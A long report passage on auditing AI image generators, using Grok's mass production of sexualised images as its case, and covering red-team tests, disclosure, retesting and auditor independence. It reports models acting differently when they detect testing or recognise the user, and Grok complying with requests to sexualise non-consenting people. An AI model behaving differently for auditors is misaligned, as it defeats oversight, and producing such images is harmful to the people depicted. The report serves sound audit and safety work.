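Two other groups counted Grok's images. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report from the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) analysed 525,000 images for the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* and estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

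| Who counted | Dates of images examined | Number examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 20,000, chosen at random | Sexualised pictures of anyone | 65% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000, not an exhaustive collection | Pictures of anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41% |

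Much of the difference comes from what each group counted. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the pictures with people in minimal attire showed women, so women in minimal attire appeared in about 43% of all the pictures. That is close to the New York Times figure, which the newspaper's reporters called conservative. The newspaper's much larger sample could not remove the difference in definitions.

The figures for children are harder to reconcile. An AI model judged that 2% of Bouchaud's images showed someone aged 18 or under, whatever they were wearing. A manual search of that 2% found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the full sample, compared with 0.5% in the other study. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The dates and definitions differed, and the manual search could find only children the AI model had picked out. Bouchaud also cautions against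 generalising beyond the images collected.

The audits counted pictures that Grok posted, so these percentages aren't attack success rates and can't show how many requests it refused. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not analyse prompts or original photographs, and says its figures don't show how many people had consented or how many of the originals were already sexualised. Red Hot Cyber described the result as 3 million "sexually explicit" images, which overstates it because the definition included ordinary swimwear.

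AI Forensics provides some evidence about consent. About 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post. This fits the many reports of people altering strangers' photographs, but the figures cover every kind of request to Grok, including ordinary questions.

#### The fall on X and the gap on Grok's own site

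By 13–14 January, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from 53% to below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). The organisation takes this as a sign that X had added some safeguards.

The users had also changed, because X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January. Verified users' share of the images rose from 22% to virtually all of them. Some of the fall may therefore reflect the change in users, or fading interest in the craze, rather than a safer system. Comparing verified users' images before and after the change would have been a better test.

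The improvement on X also did not extend to Grok's own website and app. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it was far more explicit than the images on X. The policy brief does not explain how the researchers chose the conversations, so the finding shows that the failure persisted but can't be used to estimate how common it was among all private users.

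Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that Grok refused Euronews's request for a sexual image on 20 January and replied that users could not "reliably" generate such pictures. A journalist who relied on this one attempt would have concluded that Grok's safeguards worked. But a chatbot's description of its own safeguards does not test them, and a model that failed 95% of the time would still refuse about one request in 20.

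### Why a result may not carry over

Updates can make a result out of date within days. In January, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another in clothes and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They often told Grok that the person had not consented. *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, LexisNexis' copy of the Reuters story, reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January.

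The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The data fit anything from a rise of 3 percentage points to a fall of 32. Reuters could not tell whether the model, the company's policy or chance was responsible. To separate these explanations, an auditor would need to repeat identical prompts many more times and have a record of every change the company made.

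Reuters reporters measured how often Grok complied with requests designed to test it, while AI Forensics measured what share of Grok's public pictures showed people in minimal attire. Reuters' high rates therefore do not contradict AI Forensics' finding of under 10% on X.

Results can also depend on the tester's location. X said it had added further restrictions in places where such content was illegal, but it did not name those places. The Reuters reporters worked in the United States and the United Kingdom, so their figures may not apply in Malaysia or France. An auditor should test from each country the report covers, using local accounts, since a product may also check where a user registered or pays.

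Results also depend on the tester's account type and route into the product. In mid-January, a tester with a free X account could not have generated an image that a subscriber, or a visitor to Grok's website, could still get. A report should give the date, version, country, account type and route with every rate. A rate from testing only one combination applies only to that combination.

A failure that was rare in January may also return by autumn. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X continues to host CSAM content* that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found in September that Grok had enabled users to generate child abuse material. This is serious evidence that the failure continued, but the finding doesn't include a rate to compare with January's 0.5%.

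### Systems that behave differently for testers

A system may respond differently to an auditor than to a customer, even when the version and account are the same. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception were partly due to the model's awareness of being tested.

In August 2026, the non-profit research lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues of whether models also respond to who is asking. The researchers gave Claude the same text tasks under 280 user identities, 70 from each of four groups: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude could see each user's name, email address and professional background, much as it might in a coding tool.

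In the four tasks, Claude predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to requests that might be harmful. With well-known AI figures, its average confidence in its predicted behaviour was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users. Its confidence in solving problems was 1.5 percentage points lower, and the grades it gave were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Invented employees of those figures' organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction.

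Individual names could have a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious and 8.1 points more likely to give substantial help. When the user appeared to be Emily Bender, another prominent figure in AI, Claude was 14 points more likely to be suspicious and 13 points less likely to help. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had sought this treatment. On average, Claude refused requests outright at similar rates for well-known AI figures and ordinary users.

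The team then compared Askell's name with ordinary identities on 24 models from six families. In 22 of them, confidence in predicted behaviour was lower for Askell, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The researchers had chosen her name because it had produced one of the largest effects in the first experiment, so this comparison doesn't show how models would respond to a typical auditor.

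Reading a model's reasoning would often fail to reveal the problem, because behaviour changed even in models that rarely mentioned the user. GLM-4.6, an older model, mentioned recognising the user in 64% of its reasoning records, but the newest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%.

The study measured answers to fixed text prompts, so it can't show that an image generator would behave differently for auditors. But when a language model screens requests to an image generator, the language model may receive the user's name or account details. If an image editor fails in 1% of attempts for a known auditor and 3% for everyone else, the auditor will report a third of the true rate.

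An auditor can check for this by comparing results from accounts linked to the audit with results from the unlinked accounts in the minimum access request. Detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 3% with 80% power takes about 770 independent attempts from each kind of account. The unlinked accounts should have plausible names and histories, since a new account that sends only suspicious requests may look like a test.

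Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, wants auditors to go further and sample models' behavior when the models don't detect that they are being observed. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt objects that sampling random interactions doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. The Grok audits support both views. Sampling real use revealed the scale of the abuse without giving Grok any cue that could change its behavior, but only after Grok had posted millions of pictures. A test before release might have found the fault in time to prevent them.

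## Reporting findings, fixing faults and testing again

The information an auditor provides affects whether a developer fixes a fault and whether anyone can check the fix. According to *Audit Cards*, even a technically rigorous evaluation can offer little insight if evaluators report it selectively or unclearly.

### What a usable finding contains

An engineer who reads that "the editor sexualises women" doesn't know what to change. The table shows a finding they could act on, based on the request to put a colleague on a beach and using invented figures.

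| Part of the finding | Example entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction record | Photographs, exact prompts, settings, account type, times and filter scores for all 400 attempts | The developer tries once, gets a harmless picture and closes the case |
| Version | Codes for the editor and each filter on 14 January | The developer replies that a later version solved the problem |
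| Severity | Serious: realistic sexualised pictures of identifiable adults | Engineers start with whatever is easiest |
| Affected people | Women in everyday clothes; no failures in another 400 attempts with photographs of men | An average over both sexes halves the failure rate |
| Confidence | 18 failures in 400 attempts, or 4.5% (95% interval about 3% to 7%) | Nobody can tell a pattern from a fluke |
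| Proposed fix | A stricter output filter for edited photographs of real people, and a check on how many ordinary beach pictures it blocks | The developer blocks the word "beach" |
| Retest date | 14 February, with 3,000 attempts using new photographs and wording | The repair stays unchecked |

The retest needs 3,000 attempts because the original claim was that fewer than 1 in 1,000 would fail. With only 100 attempts, the product could pass while failing 20 times as often as the claim allows.

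Auditors should limit a proposed fix to naming the check that failed and the result that a repair must achieve. They rarely know the system as well as its engineers do, and an auditor who designs a repair will later have to judge their own work.

A report must not include a picture that may be illegal. *FLARE-AI* surveys 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and finds five recurring problems, one of which concerns guidance on strict-liability cases, where good motives are no defence. An auditor therefore can't assume that a company's reporting form will warn people not to attach such a picture.

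### Whom to tell, and when to publish

Coordinated disclosure is an established practice in software security. Whoever finds a flaw privately tells the people who can fix it, gives them a limited time, and then publishes. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a case from autumn 2026 in which the security company Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs websites. PHP's maintainers led the repair while Cloudflare and other companies helped prepare protections before the announcement. Finders set deadlines because someone else may discover the same flaw and exploit it. In this case, another company, Wiz, had found the flaw independently.

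Someone who finds a flaw in PHP can report it to PHP's maintainers, but many AI flaws have no equivalent group. If a phrase makes a photo app undress people, the app's owner can block the phrase. But the fault may lie in an image model that the owner rents from another company, and other apps may use the same model. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, raised this problem at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). A flaw in a model offered through a programming interface affects the model's developer and everyone who builds on the model. Carlini found it unclear whom to tell, and his own procedure was to write a paper and put it online.

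The phrase may also work on competitors' models. Flaws often carry over between systems with similar training data or designs, as Ruth Appel explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*. But telling every affected company increases the risk that the phrase will leak before anyone has a fix.

People at the 2024 workshop disagreed about how closely AI flaws resemble software flaws. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd, argued that the process of discovering them is very similar. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence considered AI harder to evaluate because its behaviour is probabilistic and the causes of harm are hard to identify, which also makes harm hard to reduce. Ellis may be right about discovery, but repair is different because a patch to PHP can close a hole for everyone who installs it, whereas retraining an image model or tightening a filter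 may only make a failure rarer.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, has separate rules for security vulnerabilities. It defines these as reproducible flaws that people widely agree are undesirable, that attackers could soon use to cause concrete harm, and that have a feasible technical fix. Transluce generally tells the developer first. If the system is already public, Transluce generally publishes the flaw within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix it. Transluce may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw.

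Transluce classes most other problems, including hate speech and manipulation, as behavioural flaws. It decides case by case whether to give advance notice, considering whether a fix exists, whether the company is likely to make it, and whether secrecy would protect the public. Under these rules, an auditor could reasonably publish a finding about stereotypes at once, because it would help customers choose a product and be of little use to abusers.

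A phrase that gets a model to undress people in images is harder to classify. It is clearly undesirable and easy to exploit, but Transluce's examples of safeguard failures that count as security vulnerabilities involve cyberattacks, biological weapons and attacks that work very broadly. The audit contract should settle such cases in advance. If abusers are already sharing the phrase, the auditor should tell the developer the same day and soon warn the public about the fault, without publishing the phrase.

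### The proposals for a common system

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed adapting the software practice to AI. Ghosh told the workshop that the design included automated checks of reports and a process for settling disputes. Image audits need such a process because a developer can reject a complaint about stereotyping by denying that the picture is a fault.

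A larger group, with 34 authors, put forward a fuller plan in March 2025. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its three main parts:

- **A standard flaw report.** It records the system, the time, how to reproduce the flaw, which policies the flaw violates, and tags that help the recipient set priorities. For harmful outputs, it should also give the frequency of failure on relevant prompts.
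- **A reporting programme at each developer.** Outsiders could report flaws anonymously and stay in contact while the company reproduced and fixed them. The company would offer a safe harbour to researchers who followed its rules, and would consider rewards for safety flaws as well as security flaws.
- **A Disclosure Coordination Center.** This central body would receive reports and pass them to everyone who could help, such as data suppliers, developers and the websites that host models.

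Many researchers did not report the faults they found or told only one of the affected companies, and the group wanted to change this. Many developers offered only an email address, so researchers had no reliable way to stay anonymous or track a fix.

FLARE-AI, an open-source system for reporting flaws in AI, is now in use. A team released it in 2026, having developed it with organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, someone reporting a flaw must complete six fields and may see up to 30, depending on their answers. They can then send a single report to several developers, security agencies and public incident databases. According to *FLARE-AI*, they can also download the report and send it themselves. This option suits auditors whose contracts limit who may see a finding.

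FLARE-AI makes it easier to reach several companies but doesn't determine which of them must act. A recipient can fix the flaw or coordinate repairs among the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The form doesn't require it to do either. An auditor should therefore name one organisation responsible for each repair and ask it to confirm in writing.

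### How often companies respond in public

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined what happened after outsiders reported problems with the most advanced AI models. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

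The researchers classified 211 findings as adverse. To qualify, a finding had to rest on empirical evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe a possible safety hazard under the leading developers' own published safety frameworks. The researchers then applied criteria for significant risk, which 179 of the 211 findings met.

For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the findings, or 86%.

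The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The study's main weakness is that it counts a private fix as no response. If a company repaired a fault the day after receiving the report but never announced the repair, or announced it without crediting the evaluator, that fault would still be among the 86%. If companies had quietly fixed half of those 154 faults, only 77 of the 179, or 43%, would remain unfixed. Nobody outside the companies knows the real number. Some companies also had little time to respond, since a finding from August 2026 was less than four months old when the study appeared.

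The study could also make companies look better than they are. It counts a documented safeguard as a response even if nobody has retested the system, so some of the 25 responses may not have worked. The 86% therefore measures how rarely the public can trace a finding to a response, and is weak evidence of how many faults remain.

The study's abstract does not include the number of findings about image, audio or video systems, so the 86% is not a rate for those products. The selection rules probably excluded many findings about stereotypes and sexualised pictures, because developers' safety frameworks focus on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

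The researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. An auditor can write some of these procedures into a contract by requiring the developer to answer every serious finding in writing by a set date and say what it changed or why it changed nothing. Publishing those answers with the findings would remove much of the uncertainty in the Belfer figures.

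### How often to test

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* calls for independent assessments at least once a year and for audit policies that cover automated model updates and retraining. Under the European security standard ETSI EN 304 223, a system must undergo security tests before release, and its operator should test it again before deployment, according to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*.

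An annual test alone would leave faults in place for a long time. If tests take place every *T* months, and each has a probability *d* of catching a given fault, a fault that appears at a random moment will last on average

T × (1/d − 1/2) months

before a test reveals it. With a 50% chance of detection, that is 18 months for annual tests and six weeks for monthly ones.

Routine testing should take place at fixed intervals and after any important change. A new model may bring back faults that the developer had trained out of the old one. A changed filter may let more harmful pictures through, or start blocking women's ordinary holiday photographs. A new editing feature gives users another way to make forbidden pictures, and a new market brings languages and groups that the first testers didn't know.

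An incident also calls for a test, because users have found something the testers missed. The test should cover every route into the product, since the restrictions that reduced Grok's output of revealing pictures on X did not stop explicit pictures on Grok's own site.

### Old prompts and new prompts

Developers and auditors can keep a regression set, a collection of prompts that once caused confirmed faults, and rerun it on every new version. Because the prompts stay the same, a rise in failures probably comes from a change in the product. The set should also contain harmless requests, so that a product that refuses everything can't get a perfect score.

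One prompt per fault is too few to retest a fix. If a fault occurred in 10% of attempts and returns at the same rate, repeating one prompt ten times has a 65% chance of revealing it. Repeating five differently worded prompts ten times each raises the chance to more than 99%, if each prompt triggers the fault at that rate and the attempts are independent. For 40 known faults, that makes 2,000 attempts, which a program can run overnight.

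A regression set can reveal only the faults it was built to find, and it loses value once the developer has seen it. Even honest engineers may fix only the examples they have, because they check their repairs against those examples. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety results for language models and agents, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Transluce gives developers representative examples of a flaw but may withhold some of the attacks so that it can use them to verify the fix.

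Fresh tests, in which people write new prompts each time, can find new faults and protect against developers tuning a product to pass prompts they already know, but they are worse at measuring change. If failures double between April and July, the product may have deteriorated or the July testers may have been more skilful.

An auditor can show the developer examples of a fault and still test the repair on unseen prompts by randomly dividing the prompts for that fault into a shared half and a hidden half. Suppose the model fails in 5% of attempts on each half before the repair. If both rates fall to 0.5% afterwards, the repair probably works beyond the examples that the developer saw. If the rate falls to 0.5% on the shared half but only to 4% on the hidden half, the developer has mostly fixed the shared examples. Hidden prompts become less secret each time the auditor sends them to the developer's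 machines, so the auditor should replace some of them every few months.

### A year of tests for an image product

The following calendar is for an invented image generator with an editing feature. The 2,000-attempt regression set runs every month, and the calendar lists only the additional work. The January audit uses the plan for 40 testers.

| Month | What happens | Additional tests |
|---|---|---|
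| January | A new model is nearly ready | Full audit with 6,480 attempts; the developer receives the findings by 31 January |
| February | The developer repairs the faults | Retest of each repair with hidden prompts; serious faults delay the release |
| March | The model goes on sale | Check from ordinary accounts that customers get the version that passed |
| April | The auditor publishes the findings on 1 April, 60 days after notice | Fresh test: four testers, 720 attempts |
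| May | The developer changes a filter | Second regression run and 1,000 harmless requests before all users get the change |
| June | No planned changes | None |
| July | Users can now edit a photograph in several steps | Fresh test before launch: four testers, 720 attempts in long editing sessions |
| August | The developer repairs July's faults | Retest with hidden prompts |
| September | The product enters Mexico | Local workshop, then seven Mexican testers make 1,260 attempts before launch |
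| October | Users share a phrase that undresses people | Same-day test on every route, then up to 3,000 attempts after the repair |
| November | No planned changes | Fresh test: four testers, 720 attempts |
| December | The auditor reviews the year | New hidden prompts; public list of open and closed findings |

The testers make 9,900 attempts across the full audit, the three fresh tests and the Mexican test. At three minutes each, these attempts take 495 hours. The regression runs add 26,000 automated attempts. If an automated rater has passed the checks for a type of harm, people need to examine only the pictures it flags and a random sample of the rest.

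June's regression run is worth keeping even though nobody has planned a change, because a jump in the failure rate may mean the developer changed something without telling the auditor. In January, the auditor should arrange the legal clearance and photographs for tests like October's, because there will be no time once a phrase is spreading.

### Signs that the process is failing

The easiest problem to spot is a finding that the developer has closed without a retest. Many teams close a finding when an engineer changes something, but the change alone doesn't show that the fault is fixed. An outsider can ask what share of closed findings have a dated retest that records the version number and the number of attempts. If the developer reports 40 closed findings and nine retests, readers should treat the other 31 as open.

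Patches that block only a single prompt are harder to notice because the original example stops working. The hidden prompts will reveal them, as will simple changes to the wording, the language or the order of the edits. Another clue is a filter that gains one banned phrase after every report.

A fix may be late for innocent reasons, since retraining a model takes longer than adjusting a filter. A missed deadline is a warning sign when the developer offers neither a reason nor a temporary safeguard. The auditor should list how long each finding has been open, grouped by severity. If serious faults stay open longer than mild ones, the developer is probably fixing the easiest faults first.

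Selective publication can make an unsafe product look safe without anyone falsifying a result. Suppose a generator fails in 5% of attempts, and its developer commissions ten separate tests of 100 attempts each. There is about a 31% chance that at least one test will have at most one failure, and the developer could publish only that test. To prevent this, the auditor can announce each test before it starts and later account for all of them, but the auditor needs a contract that protects its right to publish.

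The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The firm found published safety results for only 31 specific models, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases, so readers can't tell whether the companies tested those models privately, perhaps with bad results, or never tested them.

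## Checking that the auditor is independent and competent

A developer that knows each audit firm's usual method can get a favourable result by choosing the right firm, without asking anyone to lie. For example, the picture of the man with dwarfism as a court jester would pass an audit that relies on a majority vote of the general public, but fail one that asks people with dwarfism.

### How a client can shape the result

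The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that AI safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected. There are exceptions, such as the Grok audits, which neither X nor xAI commissioned. But the claim is nearly true of any test that needs inside access, because the developer decides who gets it.

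Payment adds pressure even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, because an auditor may want next year's contract. The need for access can create the same pressure. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, but it couldn't do another one without the company's consent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, a leading standard for evaluators, doesn't solve this problem. AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations.

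Clients can also narrow an audit's scope. In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside safety assessors to follow, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. An auditor who tests only the areas on a company's list will miss whatever the company overlooked, though the company may know where it most needs help. A 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools also seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit. CDT had already argued in *Assessing AI* (2025) that impartial investigators need freedom to decide both what to examine and how to describe what they find.

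Some contracts let the client edit or suppress the report. When METR staff reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change. That is reassuring about this review, but under such terms the public might never learn of a review that the company had vetoed. Clients should still be able to point out factual errors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a structured process for this, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions.

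The last risk is that the client hires the auditor's staff. AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation also currently works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. METR answered no for its assessment of Anthropic, although one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. METR disclosed the talks publicly, but readers could not have learned of them from the checklist answer alone.

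Conflict-of-interest rules in older fields also cover the recent past. The journal PNAS, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before a paper's submission. An audit contract could use a similar period and bar the developer from offering jobs to the audit team until a year after the audit's publication.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to change an auditor's incentives comes from industrial pollution audits. The Indian state of Gujarat required many plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of 473 plants, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

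Plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then repeated the measurements at some plants, also chosen at random, in visits called back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors in the control group reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report that a plant met a limit when it didn't. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding auditors who were more honest.

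Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show whether assignment, payment or back-checks accounted for most of the effect.

### What carries over to AI

All three changes could work for image audits, with adjustments. Random assignment needs a pool of qualified firms. If four firms can audit an image generator in Hindi and Korean, but a rival developer owns part of one firm and a second firm helped to design the generator's filters, only two remain, and the developer will soon know both well. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic wants a system similar to random assignment for the most capable models, which would rate auditors and assign them to developers so that developers can't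 choose the most lenient one.

Paying auditors centrally is easier to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening its founding members to provide the first money. Each auditor would then depend less on the developer it audits. But the Forum is an industry body, so auditors might still avoid findings that would embarrass the whole industry. The fund would be more credible if the companies had no say in which auditors it paid.

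Back-checks are also practical, because an image audit leaves a record of every output. Suppose an auditor makes 6,480 attempts and hides 60 failures by labelling them harmless. If another team examines a random 5% of the outputs, the chance that its sample includes at least one of the 60 is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

The second team would look at only about 324 pictures. One wrong label would be a reason to check more, though it wouldn't prove dishonesty.

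The comparison with Gujarat is weaker when the harm is a matter of judgement. Two engineers measuring the same chimney should get nearly the same number, but two honest panels can disagree about a caricature. Back-checkers should therefore use the audit's written definition and the same kind of raters. They should also repeat some prompts on the same version of the product, because they can't tell from the labels whether the auditor chose easy prompts.

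A regulator also backed Gujarat's audits, and plants had to meet numerical limits. AI audits often have neither a regulator nor such limits. In the Belfer Center's study, only one of 211 adverse findings led to binding action by policymakers. Better incentives should make AI audits more truthful even without a regulator, but there is less reason to expect companies to respond as the plants did.

### Four levels of assurance

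Even an honest auditor may have seen too little to justify a confident conclusion. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, are meant to show readers how much confidence an audit justifies.

- **AAL-1** represents the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and draws conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI generally.
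- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor also examines risks across the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** would go further, with the auditor taking less for granted and covering the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
- **AAL-4** would give the auditor enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company.

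A high level means that the evidence is strong, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-2 that a company's product is dangerous. Even at a high level, a conclusion may no longer hold once the product changes. Brundage and colleagues therefore want reports to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They also want software to continuously monitor fast-changing parts of the system between full audits.

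The scale was designed for general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best, so an auditor who applied it to a stand-alone image generator would be using it outside its intended scope. Suppose the auditor tests the app with ordinary accounts and reads documents that the developer selected. Applying the description of AAL-1 to this audit gives these results.

| Statement about the image generator | Would an AAL-1 audit support it? |
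|---|---|
| "It produced a sexualised picture in 18 of 400 attempts on 14 January" | Yes, if the report describes the prompts and the judging |
| "Most of its safety on sexual prompts comes from filters" | Only as far as readers trust the filter records that the developer supplied |
| "Its training data contained no abuse images" | No, the auditor would be repeating the developer's statement |
| "Staff investigate every monitoring alert" | No, that requires company records and interviews |
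| "The developer has not hidden a worse result" | No, only AAL-4 could rule out serious deception |

An AAL-1 audit is therefore most useful for showing that a product fails. A favourable conclusion needs much stronger evidence, whereas a reader can usually trust a confirmed failure at any level because a developer has little reason to fake evidence against itself.

Brundage and colleagues include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that assess AI. These contributors know the practical problems, but their employers could benefit if demand for audits grew. People with no such interest need to test the levels.

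### Standards an auditor might cite

An audit report may also mention a standard. The best-known is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers the firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

| Standard | Status in late 2026 | What it can't tell a reader about an image generator |
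|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published and voluntary | How often the generator makes harmful pictures |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Published, for certification bodies | Whether the certifier tested any pictures |
| AEF-1 | In use by some evaluators | Whether the testers knew the languages and groups concerned |

A company could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still sell an image editor that undresses people, because the certificate covers how the company is managed, not how often the editor fails. AEF-1 addresses independence more directly. It bars the developer from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists METR, Transluce and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1.

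None of these standards sets a minimum mix of testers or prescribes tests for harms in pictures, sound or video. An auditor who cites one still has to justify who is on the team and which harms it tests for.

Red teaming has no comparably established standard. In 2025, ISO and IEC were still developing a specification for it, 42119-7. An auditor who claims to follow it should name the edition in the report and say whether it was a draft. Official guidance for evaluators is also new. NAAIMES (2026), a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first best-practice document in July. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects the guidance to make evaluations easier to compare. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence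 of people who evaluate the riskiest general-purpose models.

Commercial auditors also want clearer rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises an accord that the White House released on 29 September, in which AI companies agreed to use outside auditors or evaluators. She notes that it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She recommends minimum qualifications, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so such rules could bring it business. Her criticism is still sound, because without those definitions two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

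Desai also welcomes a new service that combines a traditional examination of a company's controls with a certificate called AIUC-1, which involves technical tests of AI agents. Testers repeat these tests every quarter, but tests designed for agents provide little evidence about an image generator.

### Checking competence

An independent auditor can still be bad at finding faults. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team's expertise should match the development team's, role for role. For an image generator, that would include people who understand training data, filters and the product's interface. But the development team may lack expertise that the audit needs. For example, if none of the developers can recognise an insult in Tamil, an audit team that copied their roles would have the same gap.

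Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine management and records. She argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. An image audit also needs the people described in the plan for 40 testers, who have local knowledge and experience of abuse. Few firms will employ all of these people. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia for audits that need several kinds of expertise.

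Qualifications can't show how many faults a team will find. A direct test would be to give each audit firm the same image generator with, say, 20 planted faults, such as a filter that ignores one language. If a firm found 12, its detection rate would be 60%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 81%. A test of this size could therefore identify a very weak firm but could not reliably rank two good ones. The faults would also have to vary, because a team that is excellent at getting the generator to produce nudity may still miss all the stereotypes in its images.

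Someone independent would have to run the exam. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with separate endorsements for each speciality, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Their model is the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. Clients would learn much more from an endorsement in image and video harms than from a general certificate in AI auditing.

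### Evaluators inside the company

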